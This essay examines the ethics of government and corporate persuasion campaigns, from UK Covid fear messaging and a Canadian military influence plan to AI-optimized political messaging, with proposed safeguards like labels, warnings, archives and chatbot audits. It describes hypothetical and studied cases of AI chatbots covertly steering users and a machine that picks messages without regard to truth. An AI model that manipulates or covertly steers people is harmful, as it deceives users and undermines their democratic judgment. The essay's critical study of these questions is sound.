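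Fear was more justified for some people than for others. The advisers suspected that complacent people were reassured by the low death rate in their age group, and for a healthy 25-year-old that reassurance was mostly correct. The honest reason for that person to stay home was the danger to older people and hospitals, and the government would have given that reason under the responsibility option.

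The threat message was easier to justify as a nudge than a data-center ad would have been, since most people did want to avoid the virus. But within days the law in England banned leaving home without a reasonable excuse, so people no longer had the free choice that a nudge is supposed to preserve. In discussing compulsory measures, the advisers also cited a survey in which 64% of adults in Great Britain said they would support putting London under lockdown. A campaign that made people more afraid would probably have increased that support too.

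*Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the paper under another title, carries a warning not to share it beyond the government and participants in SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group. The government published the paper later, so the public could not judge the advice while officials were deciding whether to follow it.

In early 2021 Gary Sidley, a retired clinical psychologist, and dozens of colleagues complained to the British Psychological Society that the government was using covert psychological techniques to frighten people without their consent. The society's ethics committee replied that psychologists had acted responsibly. Simon Ruda, who co-founded the Nudge Unit, wrote in 2022 that the amount of fear the government had willingly spread was the worst mistake of its pandemic response.

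SPI-B members, including Stephen Reicher and Susan Michie, replied in the *BMJ* in 2023 that scaring people went against their advice. They distinguish simply frightening people from helping them understand a real risk and how to reduce it. The documents partly support this. SPI-B's *Role of behavioural science in the coronavirus outbreak*, an earlier paper from the same month, lists increased risk perception among the things that might help people follow the rules, alongside good communication and support for people in isolation. But "hard-hitting emotional messaging" is a strange way to describe helping people understand a risk, and a minister who read it as permission to frighten people wasn't misreading it badly.

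The ministers' words are harder to defend. Private messages from December 2020, which the *Daily Telegraph* published in 2023, show the health secretary, Matt Hancock, planning to "frighten the pants" off everyone with a new strain of the virus and asking when to "deploy" it. The strain did spread faster, so some fear was warranted. The ads that followed in January 2021 showed patients in oxygen masks and challenged readers to look the patients in the eyes and say they were following the rules. Anyone could see those ads and who had paid for them, so they pass the publicity principle much more easily than Hancock's messages.

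### The Canadian military's plan

The Canadian military's case is clearer, because its own commander stopped the plan. *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021* (Boudreau, 2022) reconstructs the case from internal documents. On April 8, 2020, the command that runs military operations issued a plan for domestic "information operations" as part of the military's pandemic assistance. It put psychological operations staff on call to support public communications. The drafters seem to have copied much of the plan from a template for Afghanistan, as it told units to assess villages and have loudspeaker trucks and portable radio stations ready. An army review later found that the radio stations would have been illegal in Canada because the military had no broadcasting licenses for them.

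The plan aimed to get Canadians to follow the health measures, to maintain civil order, and to ensure that people were "deterred from participating in Civil Disobedience." The first aim is close to an ordinary public health goal. The third concerns protest, which is one way citizens tell a government it is wrong, and no argument for nudging justifies using military techniques to discourage it.

The command hadn't shown the plan to anyone outside its headquarters before issuing it. General Jonathan Vance, the head of the armed forces, heard about it on April 19 and ordered it stopped the next day, although it wasn't formally cancelled until later. The public found out in July from the *Ottawa Citizen*. Officers had seen the pandemic partly as a chance to practice, and one admiral called it "really a learning opportunity for all of us."

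Four internal reviews of this and related episodes followed. Daniel Gosselin, a retired general who had three weeks over Christmas to examine the plan, found no evidence that anyone had carried out unsanctioned activities, but he found that the command had claimed powers it didn't have and dismissed advice from national headquarters. A review of intelligence work found that units had unknowingly broken rules while collecting information from social media. The team in Toronto had reported on the Black Lives Matter movement, which had little obvious connection to the pandemic.

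Another review dealt with a training exercise in Nova Scotia in which soldiers practicing an influence campaign wrote a fake letter from provincial officials warning that wolves were loose in the area. A copy without exercise markings spread online. Military public affairs staff had also spent over $1 million on courses in audience analysis and behavior change from a company led by a former executive of SCL, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica.

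In November 2020 Vance ended a wider initiative that would have brought public affairs officers together with specialists in psychological operations. The civilian head of public affairs told staff that Canadians "must know that they are not targets." Seven months later, the military's acting chief and the top civilian official concluded that the effort to widen public affairs officers' role had conflicted with the government's communications policy. They sent this finding to selected journalists on the day Parliament broke up for the summer.

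A draft code of ethics from the abandoned initiative would have allowed the military to persuade citizens only until they "consider and understand the military viewpoint." Boudreau fairly calls this threshold vague and subjective, but it is worth reconsidering because it measures success by understanding, while the county's survey measures agreement. Under the draft code, an official could stop once citizens understood the message, even if none of them agreed with it.

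The plan did damage even though the military cancelled it. VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy Op Report* describes people citing Gosselin's review as proof that pandemic news coverage was psychological warfare. Questions about the military's online work have continued. Bronskill's (2026) *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* reports a national watchdog's November 2026 finding that the military may lawfully collect public information online but that its policy does too little to protect Canadians' privacy.

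### Targeted advertising by British agencies

Britain's targeted ads reached the public, unlike most of Canada's plan. Collier and colleagues found that British public bodies were combining official data with the profiles that online advertisers use. *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy* (Andrić and Kasirzadeh, 2023) dates the practice to at least 2015 and describes several of the campaigns.

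| Campaign | Who it was aimed at | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office fire safety | People who had recently bought candles on Amazon | Safety messages, including through smart speakers |
| National Crime Agency, Cyber Choices | People aged 14 to 20 with a likely interest in gaming | Warnings when they searched for cybercrime services; home visits for some |
| Home Office knife crime | Young Black people in poor parts of London | Online ads, and messages on fried-chicken boxes |
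| SuperSisters | Young British Muslim girls | A lifestyle website with hidden counter-extremism funding |

The fire safety ad comes closest to the retirement plan, because nobody wants a house fire and anyone can ignore the advice. Its weakness is that shoppers who bought candles didn't expect a government campaign to use their purchase data. A warning from a smart speaker in the kitchen would also surprise people more than a poster at a bus stop. *Study finds government using personal data to target messages* (Hitchcock, 2021) reported that the public learned of the campaign because a government communications podcast mentioned it.

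Cyber Choices went further, although Andrić and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that it reduced cybercrime. A warning that a service is illegal gives the reader a reason not to use it, at the moment when that reason is useful. But a police visit to someone's home is a strong response to an online search, and the possibility of one could make other young people afraid to look things up. The knife campaign was objectionable however many people it reached, because it relied on a racist stereotype about who eats fried chicken.

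SuperSisters came the closest of the four to trying to change people's opinions. The state wanted to counter religious views it considered extreme, and readers thought the site was independent. Research Live's *Report identifies increased police and government use of ‘influence’ tactics on public* lists three purposes for the British campaigns: informing people, changing culture and attitudes, and changing behavior. Governments can defend much of the first and some of the third as help that people would want. Changing attitudes is harder to defend, and hiding the funding of SuperSisters removed any protection the publicity principle could have offered.

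The British government has never published a full list of these campaigns, and Andrić and Kasirzadeh found that most of what outsiders know comes from advertising agencies' entries for industry awards. They propose that the government explain each campaign's content and audience, and why it chose targeting over other methods. This is stricter than the publicity principle, which requires only that officials be willing to explain. The stricter rule matters because officials who never have to explain a campaign can always believe that they would be willing to.

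*Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) examined the ads British public bodies bought on Facebook and Instagram. It found many agencies working piecemeal rather than one system for managing the public. Because Meta had restricted targeting by characteristics such as religion, agencies assembled audiences from small categories of interest, behavior and location. Meta's software then adjusts who sees an ad according to how people respond, so the ad can reach people the agency never intended to reach.

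Reaching new people helps a shop if they buy something. For a government, it means that officials may not know whom they have addressed, which makes it hard to defend the choice to those people. An ad about data centers bought through the same system would have the same problem. The European Commission's ads for its message-scanning bill show that governments already use such tools to promote their own policies.

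## Can a government claim a mandate it has helped to produce?

The European Commission ran ads to raise support for a message-scanning bill it had proposed itself. If support had risen, the Commission could have cited the rise as a reason to pass the bill. But voters' opinions are supposed to control what officials do. If officials also shape those opinions, a majority for their policy may show only that their campaign worked. This circularity argument applies even to a lawful campaign that discloses its sponsor and does not target particular people.

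### How the worry developed

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that leaders often "pretend that they have merely uncovered a program" the public already had in mind. In his account, a crowd may feel that prices are too high, but such a feeling doesn't determine a particular policy. A leader wins trust by voicing the feeling, then attaches a program to it. In the invented county, anger about electric bills could lead to a moratorium, a rule that data centers pay for their own power, or a new power plant. Whoever attaches the anger to one of these can say that the people demanded it.

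Lippmann called this "the manufacture of consent." He thought it had improved enormously because it was now based on psychological research instead of rule of thumb, and he expected it to matter more than any shift in economic power.

Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations business, saw the same thing and approved. In *Propaganda* (Bernays, 1928), he wrote that the people's mind "is made up for it by the group leaders" and that a statesman needs to know how to sway the public more than how to please it. His example was a politician who wants lower tariffs. Before giving a speech, the politician should stage exhibitions in 20 cities showing what tariffs add to prices, have prominent people wear cotton suits instead of wool to functions, and ask social workers whether expensive wool endangers the health of the poor. By the time the politician speaks on the radio, listeners will already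 be asking the questions that the speech answers. Bernays called those questions "spontaneous," although the politician had arranged for people to ask them.

The political theorist Robert Goodin treated such methods as an abuse of power. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), he defined manipulation as power used deceptively and against the presumed will of the people affected. Robert Wechsler objects in *Summer Reading*, a review for City Ethics, that nobody can know the public's presumed will. A successful opinion campaign makes that even harder, because it changes what people want before anyone measures it. Goodin also pointed out that propaganda can be accurate as far as it goes. Officials can mislead the public without saying anything false by publishing the favorable reports and leaving out the embarrassing ones.

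*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) cites mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 proof that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that always gives a result, counts every voter alike, favors neither option in advance, and responds when a voter changes sides. None of these conditions concerns where voters' opinions came from, so a county that talked 3% of its voters into a policy would still satisfy all four. Page and Shapiro therefore add that the case for doing what majorities want holds only if we accept citizens' preferences as the "bedrock" of collective decisions.

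They also use an old result about juries to help show what a campaign can damage. If 1,001 voters each have a 52% chance of judging correctly whether a data center would be good for the town, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If 30 of them instead vote as a campaign tells them, the majority's chance of being right rises to about 99% when the campaign is right and falls to about 61% when it is wrong. With these numbers, the campaign has to be right more than three times in four to improve the town's judgment.

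Public opinion is harder to change than Bernays thought. Page and Shapiro compared answers to 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points. Of the 556 statistically significant changes, only 13% were as big as 20 points, and those usually took years. PolicyEd's *How Much Can Leaders Shape or Lead Mass Opinion?* (2023) concludes that leaders can't change people's views on "doorstep" issues, which affect daily life, though they can make those issues seem more or less important. A nearby data center is about the closest AI policy comes to a doorstep issue.

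Page and Shapiro found the clearest cases of official deception in foreign affairs, because the government controls most of the information there and the press tends to accept a patriotic interpretation of it. If that is still true, official claims about an AI race with China are the ones the public is least able to check.

### Why governments can't just keep quiet

A government that never argued for its policies would be very hard to judge. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), describe how elected leaders use speeches to explain and justify their decisions. Any useful explanation will change some minds, so a rule against influencing opinion would also prevent governments from explaining their decisions.

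The political scientist Lisa Disch goes further and denies that opinion ever forms without somebody's help. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she says that only a fraction of the public knows enough about the policy options to give representatives detailed instructions. Politicians and advocacy groups tell people what the fight is about and bring them into it. Few Americans in the 1970s worried about lead in gasoline on their own, but campaigners persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. Disch also warns against waiting for people to organize themselves, because the wealthy do that most easily, usually when they think their property is at risk.

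Disch does think that leaders can go too far, and her example is the Iraq war as the journalist Mark Danner described it in 2005. The American and British governments had already decided to fight, then staged an ultimatum and a search for weapons so that the war would look like the result of an investigation. Disch considers this worse than lying, because the governments were pretending to make up their minds. By that standard, the county may argue for data centers but may not hold a public consultation after secretly signing the deal.

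Disch's *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) proposes judging legitimacy by "reflexivity", roughly how well a political system lets people notice and challenge what others claim on their behalf. This seems a better test than whether an opinion arose spontaneously, since none does. Similarly, Jennifer Hochschild's *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* suggests that as long as the public sometimes refuses to follow its leaders, an observer can ask whether it had good reasons to follow or refuse. The November 2026 votes against data centers, which President Trump had told communities to welcome, are a clear case of refusal.

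Another reply is that a silent government leaves the argument to whoever can pay for ads. In *When Government Speaks* (1983), the legal scholar Mark Yudof accepted that the government has to inform and lead, but feared that it could use the same power to falsify the public's consent. Helen Norton also treats government speech as both valuable and dangerous in *The Government's Speech and the Constitution* (2019). She stresses the importance of the public knowing when the government is speaking, which American law only partly requires.

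If a developer tells the county that bills will fall and the county's engineers expect them to rise, officials should publish the engineers' estimate. Correcting the developer doesn't justify sending out whichever of 20 messages scored highest. The reply also assumes that the government offsets private spending, but on the build-out, the White House and the best-funded private campaigners have been on the same side.

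### From 48% to 51%

Suppose the county government opposes the moratorium and campaigns against it. During the campaign, the share of residents who agree with the county rises from 48% to 51%. If 50,000 people vote, about 1,500 of them have changed sides, and the moratorium fails.

The result is binding, and a campaign's influence is no reason to overturn it, since campaigns influence every vote. But when officials also claim that the public shares their view, the strength of that claim depends on what happened to those 1,500 people.

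If the numbers came from polls rather than a vote, there may have been no change. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by 4 points through chance alone.

It matters whether residents knew that the county was behind the campaign. Goodin observed that people discount propaganda once they recognize it, so hiding the source gives one side an advantage that residents can't see. The new majority is only 500 votes above half. If 500 of the 1,500 residents who changed their minds would have changed back had they known who paid for the message, the majority depended on their not knowing.

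The claims also have to be true. People who changed sides because they learned how much tax the sites would pay will still have a good reason next year, but those who believed a false promise about electric bills agreed to something nobody will deliver. Officials can't just check each sentence, because, as Goodin points out, a report can be accurate but one-sided. A fairer check is whether the message left out a fact that would have changed many readers' minds.

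Anyone who hears only one lawyer in a trial will probably agree with that lawyer. If the moratorium's supporters had a fair chance to answer and 1,400 of the 1,500 still agreed with the county, the majority would deserve more respect than if the county had only reached people first. Targeted messages make it hard to give the supporters that chance.

The last condition is that the change in opinion persists. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the change remained after a month. If the county's 3-point gain faded at that rate, support would drop to 49.2%, and the majority for a building that would stand for 40 years would have lasted a few weeks. People forget good arguments too, so fading doesn't prove that anyone tricked them. But it weakens the claim that residents have settled on the policy, and the county could check by asking them again before it signs anything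 it can't undo.

Switching the sides is a useful check here too. If the county would have accused the moratorium's supporters of misleading voters with the same campaign, it shouldn't call its own 51% a mandate.

### Money and equal influence

The circularity argument also applies to private money, which can be used to shape public opinion that officials may then follow. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Bernays called engineering consent "the very essence of the democratic process" because anyone is free to persuade. He later did this work for the United Fruit Company after Guatemala's elected government took over some of the company's land. According to New Histories, a University of Sheffield history publication, the aim was to get President Eisenhower to intervene. In 1954 a CIA-backed coup overthrew the Guatemalan government. Bernays's campaign was one contributing factor, so a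 company with land at stake helped to shape both US public opinion and US policy.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens are entitled to an equal say in collective decisions, including when they are forming their views. His essay "Money in Politics" describes several ways wealth undermines this. The wealthy can buy politicians' votes, decide which candidates are able to run, and pay to change public opinion. They also have power that doesn't depend on persuasion, as when a developer says it will build in the next county unless it gets a tax break. Regulating AI-written messages would not affect this last kind of power.

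Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, gives a different reason for equality. In his view, democracy lets people live under common rules without being anyone's inferior, because each has the same opportunity to influence the rules. A resident with a better argument may still fairly win more people over. But a donor who gives $25 million, as two investors in Leading the Future each did, contributes as much as a million people giving $25 each, regardless of how good the donor's argument is.

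Some people defend political spending as a sign of how strongly the spender cares, but Page and Shapiro reject this defense as factually doubtful and undemocratic. How much money people have doesn't depend on how much they care, so a retired couple who fear losing their well may care more than the developer yet be able to afford only leaflets.

AI seems to help small groups, since they can now write as well as large ones. But reaching people still costs money. Suppose a developer's chatbot talks to 10% of voters and a residents' association's chatbot talks to 2%, and each conversation moves a voter's opinion 10 points toward the chatbot's side. Across the electorate, the developer gains 1 point and the association gains 0.2, a lead of 0.8 points for the developer. If both chatbots become twice as persuasive, that lead doubles to 1.6 points. When both sides have the same tools, improving them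 helps the side that can reach more people.

Goodin advised anyone looking for manipulation to start with "who wins regularly" and then trace how they win. By that test, moneyed interests did poorly in the local votes of November 2026. They may do better on permits, tax exemptions and state bills, which are less visible and seldom go to voters.

### Clogger against Dogger

In a June 2023 essay, Archon Fung and Lawrence Lessig, who study politics and law at Harvard, imagined where this competition could lead. They described Clogger, a machine whose only objective is to get its client elected. It would write individual messages for millions of voters, learn by trial and error which ones change votes, and adjust to each person's replies. Scientific American published a later version of the essay as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*.

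Clogger's messages need not be about politics. It might send an opponent's supporters a stream of sports news to bury the political messages they receive, or time ads for incontinence products to appear beside the opponent's ads. It would choose messages without regard to whether they were true, and nobody could tell which of its tactics had worked.

The opponent could hardly refuse to use a similar machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger. The side with the better machine would win, and they conclude that the election would no longer be democratic, even with the usual speeches and vote counting. The winner could not claim that voters had chosen the party's policies. Winners might then govern by using the machine to work out what would get them re-elected, which is the circle Lippmann described, with software in place of the leader.

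Their conclusion is too strong for some of what such machines would do. Elections have always partly rewarded the better campaign, and two chatbots giving accurate arguments for opposite policies would be like two skilled lawyers debating. The winner's mandate might be as good as most. A mandate is much weaker if it was won by burying the other side's message, because voters who switched for that reason never judged the policy. So the content of the messages matters more than the fact that a machine chose them.

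Clogger would also be far more effective than anything researchers have tested. It would need people to read its messages, and in Wisconsin fewer than 1% of voters answered an AI's text. Fung and Lessig wrote before the large experiments of 2025 and 2026. Their worry about rival campaigns doesn't depend on the machine working well, because each campaign manager only has to fear that the other side's machine might work.

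*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that expects more from the technology, suggests that people might keep themselves and their children away from outside arguments for fear that a rival's AI would manipulate them. In the extreme case, society would split into groups that no longer listen to each other. The essay gives highly effective persuasion a low probability and notes that humans probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers. But even a milder withdrawal would damage a county debate, because residents who suspect that every message is a trick have no reason to read the engineers' estimate either.

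### What happens when people find out

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political views are hard to shift, attention is scarce, and people discount information from sources they dislike. He worries more about trust than about persuasion. If people come to believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, confidence in elections may fall even if the meddling barely happens. He considers elected leaders who break the law with impunity a bigger danger than AI persuasion or the loss of trust.

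This is a good answer to predictions that chatbots will decide elections. It also makes hidden campaigns look worse, since a campaign that changes few minds can still destroy a lot of trust if someone exposes it. Goodin called lost credibility a "public evil," the opposite of a public good. People who catch one official lying conclude that all officials lie, so a county that deceives its residents about data centers may leave them less willing to believe its health department.

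Most of the evidence on how large the damage is comes from related cases. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2007) ran an experiment on corporate front groups, which campaign under names that hide the sponsor. The campaigns worked in the short run, but people's opinion of the sponsor fell sharply once they learned who it was. This is probably the best guide to what would happen to a developer posing as a residents' association, though it is only one experiment and it measured attitudes soon after the exposure.

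In a much larger case, involving a government, Pakistanis learned in July 2011 that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the story in a campaign against vaccines. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann (2022) compared children of different ages across Pakistani districts and found that vaccination rates then fell more where Islamist parties had more support. The case differs from persuading one's own public, since the CIA was spying and deceived foreigners. Still, the deception harmed children and a health service that had nothing to gain from it. The effect would presumably have been smaller without the Taliban's campaign, but a government that hides its actions can expect its opponents to exploit them.

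Andrić and Kasirzadeh describe how the SuperSisters website caused controversy in Britain when its secret counter-extremism funding came out. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected young Muslims' trust in other services.

Bernays was confident that knowledge of propaganda would not weaken it, unless it was "untrue or unsocial." Open campaigns do seem to survive exposure, since they have nothing hidden to reveal. If secrecy gains a campaign 1 point of support when it holds and loses it 5 points when it fails, secrecy reduces support on average whenever the chance of discovery is above one in six. By that measure, the accounts that have come to light in Britain, Canada and the United States are not encouraging for anyone planning a secret campaign.

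### When the stakes seem too high for a debate

Some officials and activists will accept all of this but say the danger is too great to wait for slow public debate. Lippmann made an early version of this argument when he wrote that many affairs "cannot wait for a referendum or endure publicity." Bernays agreed, noting in 1947 that the average American adult had only six years of schooling and that leaders facing a crisis often can't wait for people to understand it.

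Supporters of the build-out can argue that a few emotional ads are a small wrong compared with losing the AI race, because the leader may gain a military and economic advantage that nobody can later take away. Power lines and data centers take years to build, so a country that delays can't catch up by hurrying later, and China's government doesn't need to win a county vote before it builds. The neighbors who bear the noise have every reason to attend a hearing that the millions who would suffer from losing the race don't know about.

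Those who fear catastrophe can argue that if AI systems escape human control, the mistake may be permanent, and voters will have no chance to learn from it and choose differently. Someone who expects human extinction will therefore see little value in debating fairly and losing. The danger is unfamiliar and may come with little warning, while AI products are useful today. Companies can outspend the people warning about AI, and development moves faster than legislation.

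These arguments have the same form, and the public hears both at once. If high stakes excuse manipulation, they excuse it for both sides. A principle that justifies two opposing groups in deceiving the same voters can't help those voters decide which group is right.

Each side also has to assume that it is right about the policy as well as the danger. Someone can be right that losing to China would be terrible but wrong that this county's data center affects the outcome. Someone else can be right about the risk of extinction but wrong that a local moratorium reduces it, since the developer may build elsewhere. In the example of the 1,001 voters, a campaign had to be right three times in four to avoid making the town's judgment worse. Open debate is one of the main ways to find out whether a policy is wrong, so people who skip it should be less certain that theirs is right.

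Hidden persuasion also has to work. Suppose it would reverse the result in 5 of every 100 votes where somebody tried it, which is a generous assumption given the effects measured so far. If the campaigners are right about the policy 70% of the time, those 5 reversals will include an average of 3.5 good ones and 1.5 bad ones, a net gain of 2. If opponents or journalists expose 30 of the 100 campaigns, the public will learn of 15 deceptions for each net good result.

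Even when civilization is at stake, a campaign can argue openly instead of hiding, and open argument worked far better in the basic-income experiment. An advocate who says that 2 chances in 100 are worth taking is comparing a hidden campaign only with doing nothing. Discovery would also do more harm when the stakes are high, because a government that expects to ask people for sacrifices in an AI emergency, or a safety group that expects to sound an alarm, will need people to believe it.

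Opponents will copy whatever works. If both sides deceive the public equally well, their effects on the vote roughly cancel, but the public still loses trust. If one side is better at it, the richer or less scrupulous side gains, and neither side has any reason to assume that it will be the one to benefit.

Lippmann's own example shows where the emergency argument does apply. In March 1918 the French general Ferdinand Foch and Britain's Sir Henry Wilson foresaw a disaster on the Western Front and kept their views to a small circle, because a public quarrel would have destroyed the armies' confidence in their commanders. They may well have been right to do so, but they weren't asking anyone to vote on where to put the reserves. An official who can't wait can openly use whatever emergency powers the law provides and answer for it afterward. The public can then punish the official for a bad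 decision, which is much harder when the public appears to have made the decision itself.

Lippmann quoted a British officer, Captain Peter Wright, on how wartime publicity turned ordinary generals into Napoleons whom nobody could remove. The generals read the papers every morning and came to believe the publicity. An official who pays for ads to create a favorable public mood runs the same risk, because the ads will have raised the polls that should show when a policy is failing.

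Message testing can also win voters' approval for something other than what a campaign's leaders mainly want, a problem neither camp has much reason to mention. Arguments about jobs have tested better than ones about the arms race or catastrophe, so a campaign that follows its test results will talk about jobs, even if its leaders care mainly about China or extinction. If it wins 51%, those voters have approved a jobs policy, not a race with China or a halt to AI development. A government that later cites their votes for either of those purposes will be doing what Disch objected to in the case of Iraq.

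## Which safeguards and alternatives hold up?

Disclosure is the cheapest and most tested safeguard against AI-optimized persuasion. Labeling a message as AI-written barely changes how persuasive it is. Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can halve the effect, but warnings can also make people resist good arguments. The other safeguards have less evidence behind them, and a determined campaign could get around each one. Citizens' assemblies and similar forums can avoid the problem by not aiming for a particular result, though governments have rarely acted on their recommendations about AI.

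### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions moved as far as everyone else's. The margin of error rules out the label reducing the effect by more than about 1.7 points. All the messages relied on evidence, so a label might matter more for a personal story.

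A label names the author but gives readers no reason to doubt the argument, whereas a warning can. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot usually argued against the participant's view on housing or another political question. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. Their opinions moved about 48% less than those of participants who read no warning. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take did not reduce the shift further, and the warning did not measurably lower general trust in AI.

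The warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody argues with them, and no warning would prevent that. But participants read the warning just before the conversation. People might soon stop noticing a permanent line at the bottom of a chat window.

Warnings about bias also make accurate chatbots less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photo of Sam Altman with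 a politician from that party, cut the change in opinion by 28%. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

Labels inform people without protecting them. Warnings protect people from persuasion in general, whether or not the claims are true, and a campaign could exploit this. If a chatbot correctly tells residents that a developer's promise about electric bills is false, the developer's easiest reply may be to call the chatbot biased. An experiment that gave the same warning before an honest chatbot and a dishonest one would show whether the warning helps people tell them apart.

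Pop-up warnings about personality-matched ads failed, but that result is harder to interpret because Carrella and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found each ad, not whether it had changed their opinions.

Disclosing a nudge doesn't seem to weaken it, despite Bovens's suggestion that many nudges work best when hidden. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosure didn't make nudges less effective. However, 88% of those effects involved default options, such as automatic enrollment, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a lab. The small experiment with body sensors hinted that disclosure might weaken a chatbot's influence. Still, officials can't easily claim that a default must be hidden to work.

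### Public archives

An archive of a campaign's messages would let its opponents see what it tells everyone else. In the invented county, the archive could be a web page showing every version of the leaflet, who paid for it and who received it. A reporter could then notice if the developer had promised workers and neighbors different things. EU law already requires labels and sponsors' names on political ads, but residents would also need a way to compare the versions.

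Volunteers would have to spend time on the paperwork, and people who speak anonymously for fear of their employer might stop speaking. A spending threshold would exempt most of them. Larger campaigns could evade the archive by paying influencers without reporting it, or describe their audience so vaguely ("adults interested in home energy") that the entry is useless.

A campaign that has a language model write a separate text for each of 50,000 residents could obey an archiving rule and still hide what it is doing, because nobody would read the archive. The campaign should also have to file the instructions it gave the model. For chatbots, the archive could hold the instructions and a random sample of conversations, with names and personal details removed.

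### Bans on reading individual feelings

In September 2026, a committee of British MPs and peers warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) that people often don't know when AI is affecting their rights. The committee's 20 recommendations include a ban on emotion inference, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

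Such a ban would barely hinder honest campaigners, since there is so little evidence that reading individuals' feelings helps them. It should still allow crisis services to scan messages for signs of danger, and a county to count how many letters mention fear of higher bills. The ban matters most when software attributes a feeling to a named person and a campaign uses that to choose the person's message.

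A rule limited to faces, voices and body signals, like the EU's definition, would miss the county's letters. A rule that covered text would still be easy to dodge, because the campaign could replace the label "anxious" with "asked twice about bills" and write to the same people. A chatbot can adapt to a worried tone without any label. Regulators would probably do better to inspect how a campaign chose its recipients than to argue about whether its software detects emotions.

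### Independent fact-checking

Fact-checking has an advantage over warnings because it treats true and false claims differently. It also takes relatively little persuasive power from honest speakers, since false claims added no measurable persuasion in the *Science* experiments. But people couldn't check every claim themselves. A chatbot that makes 22 claims per conversation will make 22,000 in 1,000 conversations, and checking them at ten minutes each would take one person almost 3,700 hours. Software would have to do the first round, with people checking a sample and any disputed claims.

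Campaigns could evade the checkers with claims that are hard to call false. For example, "Your bill could rise by $90" is a prediction that may come true for somebody. One-sided leaflets with no false sentences would also pass.

If the county is campaigning, it can't also choose the fact-checker. Giving a checker the power to block messages would raise the same constitutional problem as Minnesota's law against false campaign claims. A checker who only publishes ratings would avoid that problem, but the people who got the leaflet might never see the ratings. The county could help by printing both sides' checked figures in its official notice about the vote.

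### Audits of chatbots

Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could detect covert steering because it has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Auditors could check whether the same questions start to get more political answers. The researchers' chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and at that rate an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing it come up at least once. One mention is weak evidence, because an honest chatbot might raise basic income too, but a few thousand conversations should be enough to show a difference from an earlier version.

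Audits hardly restrict anyone's speech. Their main weakness is that a company could steer only some users. If it changed answers only for residents of one county, an auditor elsewhere would miss the change unless residents donated their conversations. And if the slant came from a model's original training, the auditor would have no neutral version for comparison.

Auditors also need a standard for fair influence. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, a benchmark that takes its standard from deliberative polls. Organizers of these polls survey a random sample of people, have them discuss the subject in structured groups, and survey them again. A chatbot meets the standard if it moves users' views much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have. In the benchmark's experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 proposals with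 six leading models, and their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. Applying the standard to the county would first require a deliberative poll about data centers.

Companies can't count on customers to punish steering. People with the covert chatbot told Velez and colleagues that they were less inclined to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. (The researchers were paying them to use it, which may explain this.)

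### Separating the assistant from the lobbying

A company could also keep its lobbyists away from the people who control its chatbot. American banks adopted a similar separation after a 2003 settlement with regulators over stock analysts who had recommended shares to win business for their employers. An AI company could bar its policy staff from writing or approving chatbot instructions about laws that affect the company, and keep a record of every change to those instructions. When a user asks about data centers, the chatbot could mention that its maker wants to build them.

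This separation would leave the company free to lobby and advertise under its own name. OpenAI's promise not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity is a partial step toward it. But the chief executive oversees both teams, and separating them wouldn't prevent unintended bias from training. Outsiders would also need access to the records to verify the separation, so it works best with audits.

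### Asking residents without aiming at an answer

A county could hold a citizens' assembly, in which a randomly selected group studies an issue and writes recommendations, to find out what its residents would think if they had time to consider the question. The measures above would not show this. DemocracyNext's *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* proposes assemblies for data centers, arguing that companies can't get a community's consent through a communications strategy.

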